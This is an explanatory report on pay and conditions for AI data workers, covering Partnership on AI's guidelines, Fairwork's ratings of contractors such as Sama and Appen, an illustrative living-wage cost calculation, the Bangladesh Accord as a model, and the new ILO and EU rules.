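Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaigners, has written guidelines for developers. Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources* lists five:

1. Pay every worker above the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the main project.
3. Choose suitable workers for the task.
4. Give them tested instructions or training materials.
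5. Set up clear and regular ways to communicate.

Only the wage guideline is likely to require much additional investment. The other four also produce better data, so a sensible developer might follow them anyway. A pilot also helps with pay, because a developer that knows how long a task takes can set a fair rate.

DeepMind adopted the guidelines in 2022. It tested a two-page summary, a new review process and other materials with small teams before using them across the company (Partnership on AI's *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*). Research teams with a strong justification could request exceptions to most of the rules, but not to the requirements to pay a living wage and give workers a way to contact the researchers (Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*). Some researchers worried about the cost and extra time (Partnership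 on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*), which suggests that the rules required something new.

This is a good design because a team can't start a project until someone has checked the wage. But the account comes from the two organisations that created the process, and it describes what researchers had to do rather than what workers received. It also concerns DeepMind's research projects. Silva cites media reports that in September 2025 the contractor GlobalLogic fired people who worked on Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions.

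Other developers seem to have been slow to follow DeepMind in adopting the guidelines. *AI Ethics*, a blog post, found no other adopter named on Partnership on AI's website, though a company could follow the guidelines without being listed there.

### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork rates companies that sell data work. It gives up to two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Researchers combine public documents, evidence from managers and workers' accounts. They award a point only if they find enough proof, so a low score can mean that a company treats people badly or that it didn't supply evidence.

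| Company or platform | What Fairwork rated | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sama | Offices in Kenya and Uganda, 2023 | 5 |
| Sama | The same operations, 2025 | 3 |
| Appen | Office in the Philippines, 2025 | 4 |
| Appen | Online platform, 2025 | 3 |
| Remotasks (Scale AI) | Online platform, 2025 | 2 |
| Clickworker | Online platform, 2025 | 1 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | Online platform, 2025 | 0 |

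Fairwork (2025) scored 16 online platforms in a study that surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Only four earned the point for paying at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI has called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas", according to Silva.

Companies make changes when Fairwork rates them. The 16 platforms made 56 changes between the 2023 and 2025 reports, up from 17 in the previous round. The Egyptian platform Elharefa rose from 1 point to 8 after it updated its terms of service. New terms can matter a great deal to a worker in a dispute with a client, but a platform can rewrite them without spending much.

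Sama's case shows why it is worth checking later whether a company has kept its commitments. Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments it made in 2023. Sama's score fell partly because Fairwork had awarded points for promises in the earlier assessment but required evidence of results in the later one. Sama refused to let the researchers visit its sites or run a company-wide survey. They interviewed 32 workers whom they found through unions, other contacts and social media. This method may attract people with complaints.

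Sama made or promised another 22 changes during the second assessment, many of them to policies, training and the wording of contracts. It agreed to pay for compulsory meetings and corrections, which could cost a fair amount if it keeps its word. But it raised its minimum salary in Kenya by only 2.3%, to about $238 a month. Sama said it based its wages on a standard living-wage method, but it left workers' dependants out of the food costs.

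At Appen, one of the 15 changes clearly cost money, giving content moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, or about 4% of their working time. Neither company earned the point for a living wage. Public ratings seem quite good at getting contractors to make cheap improvements, but less good at getting them to raise pay.

Fairwork now also offers certification to the companies that buy data work, which are better able to pay for higher wages. A buyer can earn an "Onboard" certificate while Fairwork is still identifying problems in its supply chain. The "Endorsed" certificate is much more meaningful because it requires improvements that Fairwork has confirmed in a later audit.

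### What a living wage would cost

Suppose a developer buys 20 million hours of data work a year in Kenya. At 160 hours a month, that is the work of about 10,400 full-time employees. They earn $240 a month, or $1.50 an hour, which is close to Sama's minimum. Assume that a living wage for someone with dependants is $400 a month, or $2.50 an hour, and that payroll charges add 15%. The additional wage cost is

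20 million hours × $1.00 × 1.15 = $23 million a year.

If the contractor charges $6 an hour, the developer now pays $120 million for data work. The table compares the additional cost with this amount and with a compute bill of $40 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic was paying in the third quarter of 2026. The hours, the living wage and the contractor's price are invented.

| What the developer pays for | Additional cost ($ million a year) | Share of its data-work bill | Share of its compute bill |
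|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wages and payroll charges | 23 | 19% | 0.06% |
| The same, plus 20 unpaid hours a month per worker | 30 | 25% | 0.08% |
| A contractor's price that rises in proportion to wages | 80 | 67% | 0.2% |

This commitment is substantial relative to the budget for data work but tiny relative to the developer's total spending. Even if the developer bought ten times as many hours, the commitment would cost less than 1% of its compute bill. For $23 million, the developer could instead hire about 30 full-time lawyers at $400 an hour. The raise would be much harder for a start-up that spends half its budget on labelling, because it would increase total costs by nearly 10%.

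In the last row of the table, the contractor keeps most of the extra money. A developer that just pays a higher price can't be sure that the increase will reach workers. The contract needs to specify the wage, and someone who doesn't depend on the contractor for money should check the payroll.

### Codes of conduct without higher prices

Large technology companies already have rules for their suppliers. Amazon told SOMO that its Supply Chain Standards apply to every supplier and require safe conditions and respectful treatment. But a company can set such rules without giving suppliers the money to meet them.

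In the example, the contractor receives $6 an hour. It might spend $1.73 on wages and payroll charges and $3.87 on managers, offices and equipment, leaving a profit of 40 cents. If the developer's code requires a living wage but the price stays at $6, the contractor's costs rise by $1.15 and it loses 75 cents on every hour. It could turn down the contract, or it could raise the wage on paper and recover the money through faster targets, unpaid corrections or longer gaps between contracts.

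A contractor that follows the code would have to charge $7.15 to earn the same profit. If a competitor ignores the code and still charges $6, a purchasing manager rewarded for saving money will be tempted to choose the competitor.

Contractors are in a weak position to insist on more from their clients. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a contractor's revenue. In 2023, American workers training Google's AI through the contractor Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. But other contractors may have concluded that raising pay could lose them a major client.

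### The Bangladesh Accord

The clothing industry has tried a voluntary agreement with much stronger terms. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and two global union federations then negotiated the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Brands were free to refuse, but more than 200 eventually signed, and a brand that signed took on legal obligations:

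- Independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish what they found. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.
- Brands had to agree prices and other terms that made it financially possible for factories to carry out the repairs. They could also offer loans or pay directly.
- They had to keep their orders at similar levels for the first two years, with some exceptions.
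- Factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying their workers for up to six months.
- Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and courts could enforce the decision.

The unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers' factories. None of the AI commitments from 2023 to 2026 gives workers, or anyone else outside the companies, a comparable right to bring a case.

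By the time the first Accord ended in 2018, factories had fixed more than four fifths of the hazards inspectors had found. The rule on prices seems to have worked less well. Mark Anner, a labour researcher at Penn State, estimated in 2018 that the price American buyers paid for cotton trousers from Bangladesh had fallen by about 13% since the disaster. The phrase "financially possible" was loose enough that a brand could help one factory with its repairs while pressing the rest for lower prices.

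Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a separate agreement, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no such right to arbitration. Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial with the Alliance, published in 2024 as *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many didn't comply. Of the trial's 84 factories, the Alliance enforced the requirement at about half, chosen at random, and Boudreau compared these with the rest. Enforcement made the committees more active and led to small improvements in safety, with no sign that the factories became less efficient. The better-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement.

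Random selection makes this unusually good evidence that buyers can make suppliers follow a rule. But committees cost little, and the trial didn't test whether buyers could get factories to make expensive repairs or pay higher wages.

*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) used national labour surveys to compare garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, and found that working conditions improved considerably across the garment industry. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Accord, since the Alliance, the government and individual brands were making changes at the same time. Changes in wages are even harder to attribute to the brands, because the government raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77% at the end of 2013.

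### Work that can leave a country in days

A clothing brand that wants to leave Bangladesh has to find garment factories elsewhere with the right machines and enough trained staff, but an AI developer can send photographs to data workers in another country almost immediately.

In February 2026, Sama workers in Nairobi told two Swedish newspapers that they had been labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months after the newspapers published the story, Meta ended its contract with Sama, saying Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama disputed this (The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*). Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Whatever Meta's reason, other data workers now have cause to worry about what could happen if they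 speak out.

An agreement for data work would therefore have to cover every contractor a developer uses, in every country. Otherwise the developer could keep its promise in Kenya by moving the work elsewhere. Even with worldwide coverage, it could save money by moving the work to a country with a lower living wage. A long notice period would limit this, as would a promise to keep orders steady, like the one in the Accord. Three months' notice for those 1,108 people would cost about $1.5 million at the living wage in the example, which is very little for Meta.

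Some parts of the Accord would be easier to copy. A handful of developers buy a large share of the work, so an agreement would need few signatures. Arbitration doesn't depend on where the work takes place. Platforms already record when workers log in and what they complete, so an inspector could check hours and pay without visiting anyone. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) also assessed a company whose staff mostly work remotely in Ukraine. A binding agreement could require the kind of access that Sama refused. But login records miss the time workers spend looking for tasks, and inspectors would still have to ask workers about stress and trauma.

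A developer also has to pay a living wage every month for as long as it buys the work, whereas a factory owner repairs a staircase once. If developers agreed among themselves on what to pay, they could break competition law.

The pressure that led brands to sign the Accord may be the hardest thing to reproduce. Everyone could see the ruins of Rana Plaza, whereas the harm to data workers is spread across many countries, and many of the workers have signed non-disclosure agreements. Their organisations are also young. The Data Labelers Association in Kenya has about 1,100 members, while the Accord's union federations represent millions of people.

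### New international rules

Governments have begun to set standards for some of this work. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted its first treaty on jobs that people get through digital platforms. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty, Convention No. 193, covers pay, health and safety, social security and management by algorithm. It applies to both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty addresses.

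The ILO's treaty on platform work doesn't bind any country yet. Each government must decide whether to ratify it and put it into national law (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). It may also not cover many data workers. Sama's staff, for example, probably aren't covered because they work for an outsourcing company rather than through a platform.

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive could reach both groups, because it applies to the company at the top of the chain. Large companies will have to check whether people are being seriously harmed at their suppliers and try to prevent it, if necessary by changing how they buy. The directive protects the right to an adequate living wage, among others. Silva expects it to cover the big technology companies, even though the EU has weakened it.

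The EU adopted those changes in early 2026. The directive now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. Anthropic would meet the threshold for foreign companies if a little under 4% of its mid-2026 revenue came from the EU. The changes also removed a common EU rule on when victims can sue, capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and delayed the directive's application until July 2029. Until then, a developer that promises its data workers a living wage will be doing more than the directive requires.
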